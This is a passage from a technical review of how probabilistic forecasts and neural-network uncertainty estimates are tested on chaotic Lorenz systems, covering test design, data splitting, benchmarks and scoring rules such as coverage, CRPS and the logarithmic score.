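With 100 uncorrelated places, 35 forecasts are enough, or about a year of weather. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 0.109 and the test needs 377 forecasts, or about ten years. Adding more places at that correlation hardly helps, because the factor cannot fall below 0.1. Averaging over places can also hide faults, because intervals that are too wide in the tropics and too narrow over the North Atlantic may have the right coverage overall. In Lorenz 96, all the slow variables have the same long-run statistics, so researchers can pool them without this risk.

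Starting 3,460 forecasts 20 time units apart in Lorenz 63 requires a truth run of 69,200 time units, or 6.9 million steps of 0.01. A modern laptop can compute this run in a few seconds, while Lorenz's computer, which took a second per step, would have needed 80 days.

Even so, published tests are often much smaller than they could be. Sacco and colleagues set aside 3,000 analyses for testing but scored only forecasts for times more than 20 steps apart, which left about 500 times. The margin is then 2.6 points for one variable, or 0.9 points for all eight if their errors are independent. Their weather trial had 1,102 daily test forecasts. If there is one independent case every ten days, that leaves about 110 cases and a margin of 5.6 points at any one location.

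Counting values instead of forecasts makes a test look more precise than it is. In *Probabilistic forecast of nonlinear dynamical systems with uncertainty quantification*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a statistical method on Lorenz 96 and found that its 95% intervals contained 94.6% of 36,000 values. If the values were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. But they are not independent, because they are the 40 variables at 900 successive steps of a single forecast. Another starting state might have given a very different figure.

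### The steps of a typical test

Sacco and colleagues followed the usual order, beginning with a truth run of the one-scale Lorenz 96 system with 8 variables, F = 8 and a time step of 0.0125. Researchers normally discard the beginning of such a run, when the state is still approaching the attractor. Calvello, Carlson and colleagues (2026) discard the first 200 time units in *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem*.

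To imitate observations, Sacco and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to all eight variables every 0.05 time units, which stands for six hours. A Kalman filter then combined the observations with short forecasts to give the analyses. For a single variable, if the forecast has error variance P and the observation has error variance R, the filter calculates

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = P/(P + R).

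If P is 0.25 and R is 1, then K is 0.2, so the analysis moves a fifth of the way from the forecast towards the observation. The analysis error variance is (1 − K)P, which is also 0.2. An ensemble Kalman filter uses an ensemble, here with 50 members, to estimate P and the correlations between the errors of different variables. Sacco and colleagues report 13,000 analyses from a run of 500 time units, but one analysis every 0.05 units would give only 10,000.

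Each analysis was the starting point for a single forecast and, for comparison, an ensemble forecast. Both ran up to 3.5 time units ahead, when the error has nearly saturated. The neural networks received the single forecast at two or three lead times and had to predict the true state and the size of the remaining error at 0.05, 1 or 2 time units, which represent six hours, five days and ten days.

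A network also needs a training target, the value that it should have predicted. The true state would be the obvious choice, but weather forecasters do not have it, so Sacco and colleagues trained on the analysis and used the truth only for scoring. This works badly at the shortest lead time, because a six-hour forecast and the analysis for the same time have similar errors. If both errors have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, the difference between forecast and analysis has a standard deviation of

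s√(2(1 − ρ)).

With a correlation of 0.85, this is only 0.55s. A network that learns this value gives 90% intervals that contain the truth about 63% of the time. Sacco and colleagues also measured 63% coverage at this lead time, and it rose to 87% when they trained on the true state. At longer lead times, the forecast error is much larger than the analysis error and nearly independent of it, so it matters little whether the network is trained on the analysis or the true state.

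Sacco and colleagues used 7,000 analyses for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They used the training cases to adjust the network's weights, and the validation cases to decide when to stop training and which settings worked best. They tried 20 combinations of two settings, with five networks for each. Because the validation cases influence these choices, a good score on them is weak evidence that a network will do well on new cases, so the published scores have to come from the test cases.

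### Perfect-model and imperfect-model tests

In a perfect-model test, the truth run and the forecasts use the same equations, so every error comes from the initial state. Researchers can then see whether a network has learned where on the attractor errors grow quickly. An ensemble run with the true equations is a demanding benchmark, since no method can do better on average when the ensemble's initial states are well chosen. The test therefore favours ensembles over networks, because a real ensemble also has to represent model error.

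An imperfect-model test uses different equations for the truth and the forecasts. Sacco and colleagues generated the truth with the two-scale system at F = 20, and their forecast model replaced the fast variables with a straight-line closure. (The published slope is 19.16 and the constant is −0.81, but the two numbers have probably been swapped, because a slope of 19.16 would make the variables grow without limit.) The network has to correct the forecast model's systematic errors as well as estimate the remaining uncertainty.

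The difference in scores between these two tests does not measure the effect of model error alone. The forcing changed from 8 to 20, the truth gained a second scale, and the analyses became worse because the data assimilation relied on the faulty model.

Leaving out fast variables tests an uncertainty estimate better than Lorenz and Emanuel's 5% cut in F does. The cut changes every rate of change by the same 0.4, an error that a network could in principle learn to remove completely, whereas the missing variables leave scatter that it could not completely remove.

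### Tests of emulators

An emulator replaces the equations altogether. In the simplest test, researchers train it on noise-free records of the complete state and start its forecasts from exact states. The forecast errors then come only from the emulator, although chaos amplifies them, and more data or a better network would reduce them. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the emulator represents an uncertain initial state.

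Some researchers make the task harder by hiding variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave their networks only the 8 slow variables of the three-scale system. Calvello and colleagues gave theirs 30 of the 40 variables of Lorenz 96 over the past five time units, and asked for the next 0.2. Hidden variables do not necessarily make the future uncertain, however. In Lorenz 63, a continuous and exact record of X is enough to recover the other two variables. Rearranging the first two equations gives

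Y = X + (1/σ) · dX/dt

Z = r − (Y + dY/dt)/X.

The second formula fails only when X is zero. The same exception appears in the analysis by Calvello and colleagues, who leave the corresponding question for Lorenz 96 open. Noise ruins the method because it makes the calculated rates of change very inaccurate. A test with hidden variables but no noise may therefore involve much less uncertainty than real observations with the same variables missing.

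Nguyen, Ouala and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Deep Learning for the Identification and Reconstruction*, trained emulators on noisy observations. For Lorenz 63, the noise was between 8.5% and 66.7% of the system's standard deviation. Training an emulator to predict each observation from the previous one works poorly in this setting, because the emulator tends to fit the noise. It also ignores earlier observations, which help to estimate the present state, even though the true next state depends only on the present one.

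Their method estimates the true states and the equations together, and they used the true states only for testing. The task was made easier because the part of the network that represents the equations can match the Lorenz equations exactly, and because the short test forecasts started from exact states. The forecast scores therefore measure how well the method recovered the equations from noisy data, but not how well it would forecast from noisy observations.

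### Closure tests and changed forcing

A closure test keeps the known equations for the slow variables and uses the closure only to replace the effect of the fast ones. Kühbacher and colleagues took 300 exact states from a two-scale truth run, spaced 20 time units apart so that they were practically independent. They perturbed each state in 20 ways and ran every perturbed state 20 times with different random numbers in the closure, for a total of 120,000 forecasts per closure. In a weather centre's ensemble, the initial state and the random numbers usually vary together, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them caused the spread. Running every combination let Kühbacher and colleagues average over the random numbers to find the effect of the initial states, and average over the initial states to find the effect of the random numbers.

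Their perturbations were independent in each variable and equally large everywhere. Real analysis errors are larger in directions where errors have recently grown, so they often grow faster at first. This kind of closure test can show how a closure contributes to the spread, but the balance between the contributions from the closure and the initial errors could be different in a real forecast.

In a test with a changed forcing, researchers train a network at one value of the forcing F and test it at another. This matters for uncertainty because a network may have learned how fast errors grow in its training data without learning what determines the rate. In Lorenz 96, small errors double in 2.1 days at F = 8 and in 1.5 days at F = 10, so over five days they grow by factors of 5.2 and 10.1. If a network trained at F = 8 kept the same error growth at F = 10, its standard deviations for a five-day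 forecast would be about half the correct size, and its 90% intervals would contain the truth only 60% of the time.

*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this type. Participants receive three long runs, each with a different, undisclosed value of a parameter, and a short record at a new value, which they must continue. The new value lies between the training values in one task and outside their range in another. The score measures only forecast accuracy, so a network that widened its intervals under unfamiliar conditions would not score higher for doing so.

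The settings of these studies vary widely:

| Study | System | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacco and colleagues | Lorenz 96, 8 slow variables, one or two scales | 7,000 analyses | 3,000 analyses |
| Gu and colleagues | Lorenz 96, 40 variables, F = 8 | 100 exact steps of one run | the next 900 steps of that run |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Lorenz 96, three scales, F = 20 | exact slow variables, 0.005 units apart | 100 sequences of 2,000 steps |
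| Calvello and colleagues | Lorenz 96, 40 variables, F = 8 | 160,000 exact sequences of 30 variables | 2,000 sequences |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Lorenz 63 and Lorenz 96 | 200 noisy sequences of 150 points | 50 sequences |
| Kühbacher and colleagues | Lorenz 96, two scales, F = 20 | one long exact run | 300 exact starting states |

### Choices that change the verdict

Forecasts stay accurate for much longer when they start from exact initial states. Lorenz 63 takes about 38 time units to amplify a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ to a size of 1, but only 2.5 to do the same with an initial error of 0.1. An emulator may therefore track the truth for many time units in a test that starts from exact states, yet have no advantage over a much cruder emulator when both start from real observations.

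Knowing the exact state also complicates the scoring of ensembles. In an operational ensemble, the members scatter around an analysis that has errors of its own. Kühbacher and colleagues scattered theirs around the true state, so the ensemble mean began with almost no error. With perfect equations, and while errors remain small, the mean of 20 such members has an error of only 1/√20, or 22%, of the spread, so even a perfect closure would seem to have too much spread at first. The finding that several of their closures had too little spread is therefore stronger. For the same reason, a close match between spread and error at a short lead time is less reassuring than it would be in an ordinary ensemble.

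The way researchers split data into training and test sets can also inflate a score. Successive analyses in the tests by Sacco and colleagues are 0.05 time units apart, and in the 40-variable system a small error grows by only about 9% in that time. If such a record were shuffled before it was split, nearly every test case would have an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and a network could do well by memorizing. It is safer to cut the record into long blocks, with gaps at least as long as the longest forecast, or to start the test runs from new states. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew 100 pairs of training and test sequences from their long run, and the two sequences in each pair did not overlap.

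Even with separate runs, a network may succeed on Lorenz 63 through memorization, because the attractor has such a low dimension. The Lyapunov exponents imply a dimension of 2 + 0.905/14.572, or about 2.06. A network therefore needs very roughly 10^2.06, or 115, well-placed examples to have one within a tenth of the attractor's width of any new state. For Lorenz 96 with 40 variables, whose attractor has a dimension of about 27, the same estimate gives 10^27 examples.

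Lead times are difficult to compare between papers. One time unit is 0.9 Lyapunov times in Lorenz 63, 1.7 in the one-scale Lorenz 96 system (using the exponent of 1.67 given by Nguyen and colleagues), and 4.5 in the three-scale version of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Accuracy for one time unit is therefore a much greater achievement in the three-scale system. Nguyen and colleagues' sequences all have 150 points, but they cover 1.4 Lyapunov times in Lorenz 63 and 12.5 in Lorenz 96.

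Converting to Lyapunov times can introduce errors. Gu and colleagues give a Lyapunov time of about 1.58 for their simulation and conclude that their forecast was precise for more than three Lyapunov times, or 500 steps of 0.01. But 1.58 looks more like the Lyapunov exponent than its reciprocal, the Lyapunov time. With an exponent of 1.67, a Lyapunov time is 0.60 time units, so the forecast was precise for about eight Lyapunov times. The forecast again started from the exact state, and the researchers also supplied the exact rates of change and specified which four variables affect each rate.

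Researchers can also tune a network, deliberately or not, to the test cases. Networks start training from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can have different test scores. Wyder and colleagues warn that a researcher can retrain until a good score appears. Uncertainty estimates are especially easy to tune, because multiplying every standard deviation by one constant can produce almost any coverage. If the researcher chooses that constant using the test data, 90% coverage on those data is not evidence of skill, and the constant may be wrong when the forcing changes. For this reason, Kühbacher and colleagues did not adjust the strength of the random noise in their closures after training.

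### Benchmark collections

Standard data sets and scores remove some of this freedom. In *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, Gilpin (2021) argued that results from a single system such as Lorenz 63 may not generalize, and assembled 131 chaotic systems from fields such as climate science, neuroscience and astrophysics. The training and test runs of each system start from different states, and Gilpin matched the sampling intervals to each system's dominant timescale, which makes lead times more comparable. The benchmark's eight measures of forecast error all compare a single predicted value with the true one, so none of them evaluates uncertainty. *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (2023) later used 70 of the systems to test how well algorithms recover the equations from data.

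The Common Task Framework of Wyder and colleagues covers Lorenz 63 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic patterns along a line. Participants submit forecasts for a test set that the organizers keep hidden, so they cannot choose their best run by scoring it themselves. There are twelve scores for each system, covering clean, noisy and scarce data as well as changed parameters. For short forecasts and for the removal of noise, the score is

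100 × (1 − size of the error/size of the true values).

A model that always predicts the average gets a score of about 52 on the clean short forecast for Lorenz 63, so a score of 50 there means no skill. For long forecasts of Lorenz 63, the framework compares histograms of each variable over the last 500 steps.

None of the twelve scores measures forecast uncertainty. The histograms show how often one run takes each value over time, not which values are possible at a particular time. The framework reports a standard deviation beside many scores, but this describes how much the score varied. Participants submit one value for each variable and step, and cannot state how certain they are.

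*Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge* (Lu, 2026) shows that a forecast can score well without being a good forecast. Since the histograms ignore the order of the values, Lu filled the last 500 steps of some forecasts with typical values from simulations, shuffled separately for each variable. The result is not a possible path of the system, but the public score rose from 82.81 to 83.62. For the short forecasts, Lu fitted the Lorenz equations directly to the data.

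Lu also used the public leaderboard to decide which changes to keep. A hidden test set gives less protection against overfitting when participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Lu's own checks were a poor substitute for the leaderboard. They suggested that one change would add about eight points to one of the twelve scores, which should have raised the average by 0.67, but the average rose by only 0.08.

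Researchers could still use these collections to study uncertainty. Gilpin's includes the equations of every system, so they can run large ensembles to estimate the correct forecast distribution. They would have to supply the uncertainty scores themselves.

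## How an uncertainty estimate is scored

Researchers average scores over many forecasts because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast distribution was right. An average can still hide faults, and which faults it hides depends on the score used.

### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe the aim of probabilistic forecasting as making the forecast distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities agree with what happens. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, which depends only on the forecasts.

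Calibration on its own is easy to achieve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that the climatological frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, though not an informative one. In the 40-variable Lorenz 96 system with F = 8, a forecaster could ignore the current state and always give a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 3.6. The 90% intervals would be about 11.8 wide and would contain the truth about 90% of the time at every lead time. A network whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 could give calibrated 90% intervals only 3.3 wide.

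A trained network can be better calibrated than another and still forecast much less accurately. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021) compared several networks on Lorenz 63 in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*. They measured calibration error, the gap between stated and actual coverage. The network with the smallest calibration error, 0.027, had a typical forecast error about twelve times that of a network with a calibration error of 0.038.

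### Interval coverage

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, is the simplest check of calibration. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations.

An interval can have the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in particular states. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in half of all states and 1.5 in the other half. A forecaster who always gives ±1.92 as the 90% interval will be right almost every time in the low-error states and 80% of the time in the high-error states, which averages to 90%. In the high-error states, where the interval matters most, outcomes fall outside it twice as often as they should. Coverage also doesn't measure how far outside the interval an outcome falls.

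Sorting the forecasts into groups can reveal such faults. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, calculates the mean of (error/stated standard deviation)² in each group, which should be 1 whatever the shape of the error distribution. Grouping by the stated uncertainty tests "consistency", and grouping by the network's inputs tests "adaptivity". The constant interval in the example passes the consistency test because all its forecasts fall into one group, but it fails the adaptivity test when the groups separate quiet states from active ones.

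### Spread and error

In a perfectly reliable ensemble, the members and the true value come from the same distribution, as *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) explains. If that distribution has variance σ², the mean of N independent members differs from the distribution's mean with variance σ²/N, and the true value differs from it with variance σ². The two differences are independent, so their variances add:

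average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/N) × average ensemble variance.

Here the variance of each ensemble is the sum of squared deviations from its mean, divided by N − 1. Forecasters commonly make this comparison for short- and medium-range ensembles, according to *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024).

Dividing by N instead of N − 1 changes the factor to (N + 1)/(N − 1). *Using Probabilistic Machine Learning to Better Model Temporal Patterns in Parameterizations* (Parthipan, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) divides by N in its tests of closures for the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, which use 40-member ensembles. At that size, dividing by N makes the spread of even a perfect ensemble 2.5% smaller than its error. With five members, the spread would be 18% smaller.

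A small ensemble also distorts coverage. In their weather trial, Sacco and colleagues compared their networks with a five-member ensemble, calculating its intervals from its mean and standard deviation. Five members give only rough estimates of both, so even a perfect ensemble of that size would get only 79% coverage from its 90% intervals. The ensemble's small size therefore probably explains part of the networks' advantage in coverage.

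An ensemble that is both biased and too wide can still have a spread that matches its error. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1, but a large ensemble has a spread of 1.25 and its mean is always 0.75 too high. The average squared error is 1 + 0.75² = 1.25², so the root-mean-square error equals the spread. Removing the bias first would show that the ensemble is too wide. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, removed the bias from each member of their weather ensembles, using that member's errors over a 14-day window.

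An ensemble with the same spread every day can also pass if that spread is the right size. Researchers therefore often check whether the stated uncertainty rises and falls with the error.

### Why the correlation with the error cannot reach 1

Sacco and colleagues scored uncertainty estimates by correlating the stated standard deviation with the absolute error. A forecaster who always states the right standard deviation still cannot reach a correlation of 1, because an error can turn out small when large errors were likely.

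To find the highest possible value, write the error as σz, where σ is the correct standard deviation for that forecast and z is an independent random number from the standard normal distribution. Let σ have mean m and standard deviation s across forecasts. The average of |z| is a = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. Therefore

covariance of σ and |σz| = a(m² + s²) − m · am = as²

variance of |σz| = m² + s² − a²m².

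Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

correlation = as / √(s² + (1 − a²)m²).

With m = 1 and s = 0.5, this is 0.399/0.783, or 0.51. The correlation is close to zero when σ hardly varies, and approaches a, or 0.80, when σ varies greatly relative to its mean. Grimit and Mass give the same upper limit. They also report that the logarithm of the spread in real weather ensembles typically has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. If the spread has a log-normal distribution, as in their simulations, a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53.

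A low correlation may therefore mean only that the uncertainty varies little. Whitaker and Loughe concluded in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (1998) that spread is most useful as a predictor when it is unusually large or small. For the same reason, comparing correlations between two Lorenz systems is misleading if error growth varies more in one than in the other. The slides *Verifying relationship between ensemble forecast spread and skill* call the raw correlation misleading and propose a normalized version and one that sorts forecasts into bins.

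A researcher can also find the highest possible correlation by simulation, drawing artificial errors with the stated standard deviations and calculating the resulting correlation. However, Pernot found that the result depends too much on the assumed shape of the error distribution. In the example above, replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values, lowers the maximum from 0.51 to 0.45.

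A high correlation does not guarantee calibration either. If a network's standard deviations are all ten times too large, the correlation is the same as if they were the right size. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) makes the same criticism of rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

Combining lead times can produce a high correlation even if the forecaster has no skill. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 at a short lead time and 1.5 at a long one, in every state. A forecaster who knows only these two values has a correlation of zero at each lead time, but pooling equal numbers of forecasts from both raises the correlation to 0.51.

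### Rank and PIT histograms

A rank histogram tests the whole forecast distribution. The researcher sorts the N members of each ensemble and records which of the N + 1 gaps contains the true value, including the regions below the lowest member and above the highest. If the truth comes from the same distribution as the members, every gap is equally likely and the histogram is flat. Usually, a U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. Even for a perfect ensemble, the truth lies outside the range of the members in 2/(N + 1) of cases, which is 4% with 50 members and 33% with five.

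For a forecast with a continuous distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. If the forecasts are correct, 10% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, 10% in the next tenth, and so on.

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are right, because opposite biases can cancel, as Sacco and colleagues warn. Let G(x) be the correct probability of a value no higher than x, and suppose a forecaster uses these two distributions equally often, at random:

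F₁(x) = ½[G(x) + G(x − 1)], which is biased upwards

F₂(x) = ½[G(x) + G(x + 1)], which is biased downwards.

If F₁ equals u at x, then F₂ equals u at x − 1. The PIT value is therefore below u with probability G(x) when the forecaster uses F₁ and G(x − 1) when the forecaster uses F₂. Their average is F₁(x), which is u, so the histogram is exactly flat even though every forecast is wrong.

On Lorenz 63, a network could have opposite biases on the two lobes of the attractor. Separate histograms for the two lobes would then slope in opposite directions.

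### The logarithmic score

The checks so far test particular properties of a forecast. A proper score instead gives each forecast a penalty, and no other distribution has a lower average penalty than the correct one. The score is strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher average penalty. A forecaster therefore cannot lower the average penalty by overstating or understating the uncertainty, and an informative calibrated forecast scores better than the climatological distribution.

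The logarithmic score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

ln(σ√(2π)) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalizes wide distributions, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to the stated uncertainty. If the errors' actual standard deviation is τ, the second term averages τ²/(2σ²), and the total is lowest when σ = τ. Machine-learning papers call this score the negative log-likelihood. Pernot cautions against using the formula for a normal distribution when errors with the same stated uncertainty are not normally distributed.

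A few bad cases can dominate the average. An error of ten times the stated standard deviation adds 50 to the second term, as much as 100 ordinary forecasts combined. Scoring an ensemble this way also requires fitting a density curve to its members, and the choice of curve affects the score.

Parthipan and colleagues trained closures on two-scale Lorenz 96 data with F near 20 and tested them at F = 28. A cubic closure had a better average log-likelihood than a recurrent neural network (4.05 against 2.69, where higher is better), but it was unusable because its simulations blew up, while the network's did not. Likelihood is computed for each step of 0.005 time units from the true preceding states, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a simulation. The network's average was low mainly because a tiny number of segments had extremely poor likelihoods. Its random noise had a fixed size, which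 was too small for those segments.

### CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the cumulative forecast distribution F with a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx,

where H is 0 for negative values and 1 otherwise. An equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E means the average, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the typical distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. The score has the same units as the variable, and for a single forecast without any spread it is simply the absolute error. Some researchers also train networks to minimize it.

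Suppose an ensemble has members 1 and 3, and the outcome is 2. Both members are 1 away from the outcome, so the first term is 1. The plain estimate of the second term uses all four ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Their distances are 0, 2, 2 and 0, with an average of 1, so

plain CRPS = 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5.

The integral gives the same value because F is ½ between 1 and 3, so the squared difference is ¼ over a width of 2.

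The corrected version, often called the fair CRPS, leaves out the pairs of a member with itself. The remaining two distances are both 2, so

corrected CRPS = 1 − ½ × 2 = 0.

The plain CRPS treats the ensemble as the complete forecast, with probability ½ on exactly 1 and ½ on exactly 3. The corrected CRPS treats the members as a sample and estimates the score of the distribution they came from. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution are almost never identical, so including the self-pairs makes the distribution's spread look too small. The corrected score is 0 for any outcome between 1 and 3, so a zero in one case does not mean the forecast was perfect, and only the average over many cases is meaningful.

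Without the correction, small ensembles score worse than large ones drawn from the same distribution. For a perfect ensemble with normal errors, the plain CRPS is on average 1 + 1/N times the correct value, which is 20% too high with five members and 2% too high with 50. An ensemble drawn from too narrow a distribution can also score better than one with the correct spread. With normal errors and an unbiased forecast, the plain CRPS is best when the distribution's standard deviation is 0.38 times the correct value for two members, or 0.83 times the correct value for ten.

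The correction assumes that the members are independent. A forecaster who always issued the pair −1,000 and 1,000 would get a corrected score of 0 for every realistic outcome. If each member were instead drawn independently from those two values, the two members would be equal half the time, and the corrected score would then be about 1,000.

CRPS is also less sensitive to a wrong spread than one might expect. The following table gives average scores for normal forecasts with the correct mean, when the correct standard deviation is 1:

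| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average logarithmic score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.23 | 0.610 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 1.48 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| 1.25 | 96% | 1.46 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.74 | 0.656 |

A standard deviation that is 20% too small reduces coverage to 81% but raises the CRPS by only 1%. Small gains in CRPS can therefore be important. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 perfect 50-member ensembles whose spread varied about as much as in real ensembles. Using each forecast's own uncertainty, rather than the same error distribution every time, improved the CRPS by only 6%.

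### The energy score for several variables

All these scores treat each variable separately, so a forecast can score perfectly on every variable and still describe impossible states. Suppose two variables are either both 1 or both −1, with equal probability. A forecast that gives equal probability to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has the correct distribution for each variable, but neither state ever occurs.

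The energy score extends CRPS to several variables by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between two complete states:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

In the example, the correct forecast has an energy score of 0.71 and the impossible one has 1.29. But the score responds weakly to smaller mistakes. If two normal variables with equal variances have a correlation of 0.9 and a forecast treats them as independent, its energy score is only about 4% worse than the best possible.

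The variogram score tests the relationships between variables more directly. For each pair of variables, it compares the absolute difference that occurred with the average absolute difference in the forecast, then squares the discrepancies and adds them up. But Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the score does not change if every forecast value shifts by the same amount, or if all of them change sign. A forecast that is 10 units too high everywhere would therefore not be penalized for that error. They add the variogram score to a strictly proper score and prove that the sum is strictly proper.

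### Comparison with the true distribution

In a Lorenz system, researchers can compare a forecast with the correct distribution itself, which they obtain by brute force from a large number of runs of the true equations. If G is the correct distribution, the average CRPS of a forecast F exceeds the best possible average by

∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx.

The excess over the best possible score is zero only when the forecast is correct. In the table, it is 0.006 for the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8. Even a correct forecast has a CRPS of 0.23 when the outcome equals the mean and 1.45 when it is two standard deviations away, so a researcher with outcomes alone would need about 230 independent cases before the difference of 0.006 was larger than its margin of error. A researcher who knows the correct distribution can measure the difference at a single starting state, and so find where on the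 attractor the network is wrong.

### Lyapunov exponents and long-run statistics

Researchers can test whether an emulator amplifies errors at the right rate by measuring its Lyapunov exponent from two nearby runs and comparing it with the known value, which is 0.906 for Lorenz 63. If an emulator had an exponent of 0.8, a small initial spread would be e^(−0.106 × 5), or 59%, of the correct size after five time units. If the emulator contains noise, both runs must use the same random numbers, because different numbers would drive the runs apart even if the emulator didn't amplify errors. The exponent is a long-run average, so an emulator can have the right value and still amplify errors too much in some states and too little in others.

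A long free run shows whether the emulator or closure has the right climatological distribution. Parthipan and colleagues ran each of their closures for 50,000 time units and compared histograms of the slow variables with those of the full system. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q ln(q/p) over all bins, where q is the true share of values in a bin and p is the simulated share. They also split each run into five parts to check that the differences between closures were larger than the sampling error.

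A closure can match the histogram of a single variable and still miss the system's separate regimes. At F = 20, the full system alternates between a common pattern with two waves around the ring and a rarer one with a single wave. The cubic closure did not reproduce these two regimes, although its divergence for single values was only 0.004. A generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network, reproduced both regimes but spent too much time in the rarer one. Its divergence was higher than the cubic closure's both for single values, at 0.010, and for the wave patterns, at 11.6 against 3.9. Neither divergence therefore showed which closure had the right number of regimes.

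### Dynamical errors

Two forecasts with equally large errors can differ in how realistic they are. In *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, Fang and Mengaldo (2025) measure this with two properties of each state. The local dimension d describes the number of directions in which the system varies near that state. To calculate d, they find the closest 2% of states in the training record and take the negative logarithm of each distance. They then fit an exponential distribution to the amounts by which these values exceed the 2% threshold, and d is the reciprocal of the distribution's scale. The inverse persistence θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the system leaves the state's neighbourhood sooner. The dynamical error is the difference between the forecast's value of d or θ and the true value.

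Four types of network were trained on Lorenz 63 to minimize the squared error one step of 0.01 time units ahead. Errors tended to be larger in states with high d and θ. The network with the lowest squared error did not have the lowest dynamical error. This result is weak because, in the best training runs, the network with the lowest dynamical error had an error in d only 1% smaller, and retraining the same type of network could change that error by far more.

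The networks differed much more clearly when they ran on their own output. Three remained stable for ten Lyapunov times, although one of them, a convolutional network, stopped producing some kinds of state after about two. The fourth, a graph neural network, broke down after about one. This was not apparent from its one-step errors. Its squared error, the usual measure, was the second lowest of the four, and its dynamical error in d was the smallest in the best runs.

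Even a perfect model would have dynamical errors that grow with lead time if it started from a slightly wrong state, because it would eventually reach a different part of the attractor, where d and θ differ. Growing errors therefore do not by themselves show a loss of realism, which is how Fang and Mengaldo interpret them. Their comparison of the overall distributions of d and θ avoids this problem, since a perfect model would keep the right distribution. The values of d also become less trustworthy when a forecast leaves the attractor, because the forecast then has few close neighbours in the training record.

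They applied the same measures to 2020 forecasts of sea-level pressure over southern Asia and the surrounding seas by two AI weather models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Both models systematically underestimated d, and the range of d and θ in their forecasts shrank as the lead time increased to ten days, which would be consistent with smoothing from training on squared error. The ordinary error of six-hour forecasts was fairly even through the year, while the dynamical errors varied considerably from month to month. In the longer forecasts, the error in d was especially large for six target times, whatever the starting date. Several areas of low pressure were usually present at those times, so the models may have difficulty with multiple cyclones.

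## Networks that predict the error of a single forecast

A weather centre that cannot run an ensemble still has one forecast for each day and an archive of earlier ones. A neural network can learn from that archive which kinds of forecast tend to be wrong. Given a new forecast, it returns two numbers for each variable: a corrected value and the variance of the remaining error. Such a network is an external error model, meaning that it works on the finished forecast and does not change the weather model's equations.

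In 1994, David Nix and Andreas Weigend described networks that output both a mean and a variance. Sacco, Zhen and colleagues tested such a network on a low-dimensional chaotic model in *Quantification of forecast uncertainty using neural networks* (2020), first with purely random errors and then with systematic errors as well. Members of the same group later compared three ways of training such networks in the eight-variable Lorenz 96 experiment described above.

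### From one forecast to a mean and a variance

For a five-day forecast, Sacco and colleagues used two separate networks, one to return the corrected state and one to return the variances. Each network takes the forecast states at zero, two and a half and five days, which is 24 numbers for eight variables. Each has two hidden layers of 50 units and about 4,200 adjustable weights. The last step of the variance network is a function that keeps its outputs positive.

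Seventeen trials on five-day forecasts with an imperfect model determined the choice of inputs. States from before the target time helped more than those from after it, and three widely spaced states worked better than one or two. Model error builds up during a forecast, so the states the forecast passes through help predict its final error.

Sacco and colleagues first trained the correcting network to minimize the squared difference between its output and the analysis. This difference is smallest, on average, when the network outputs the mean of the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. They then trained the variance network on the errors of the corrected forecasts. If the corrected forecasts are still biased by an amount b in some states, the variance network learns the true variance plus b² there, so the remaining bias counts as uncertainty.

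### Three losses for the variance

Let s be the variance that the network states for a given forecast, and ε the error of the corrected forecast. The three losses are:

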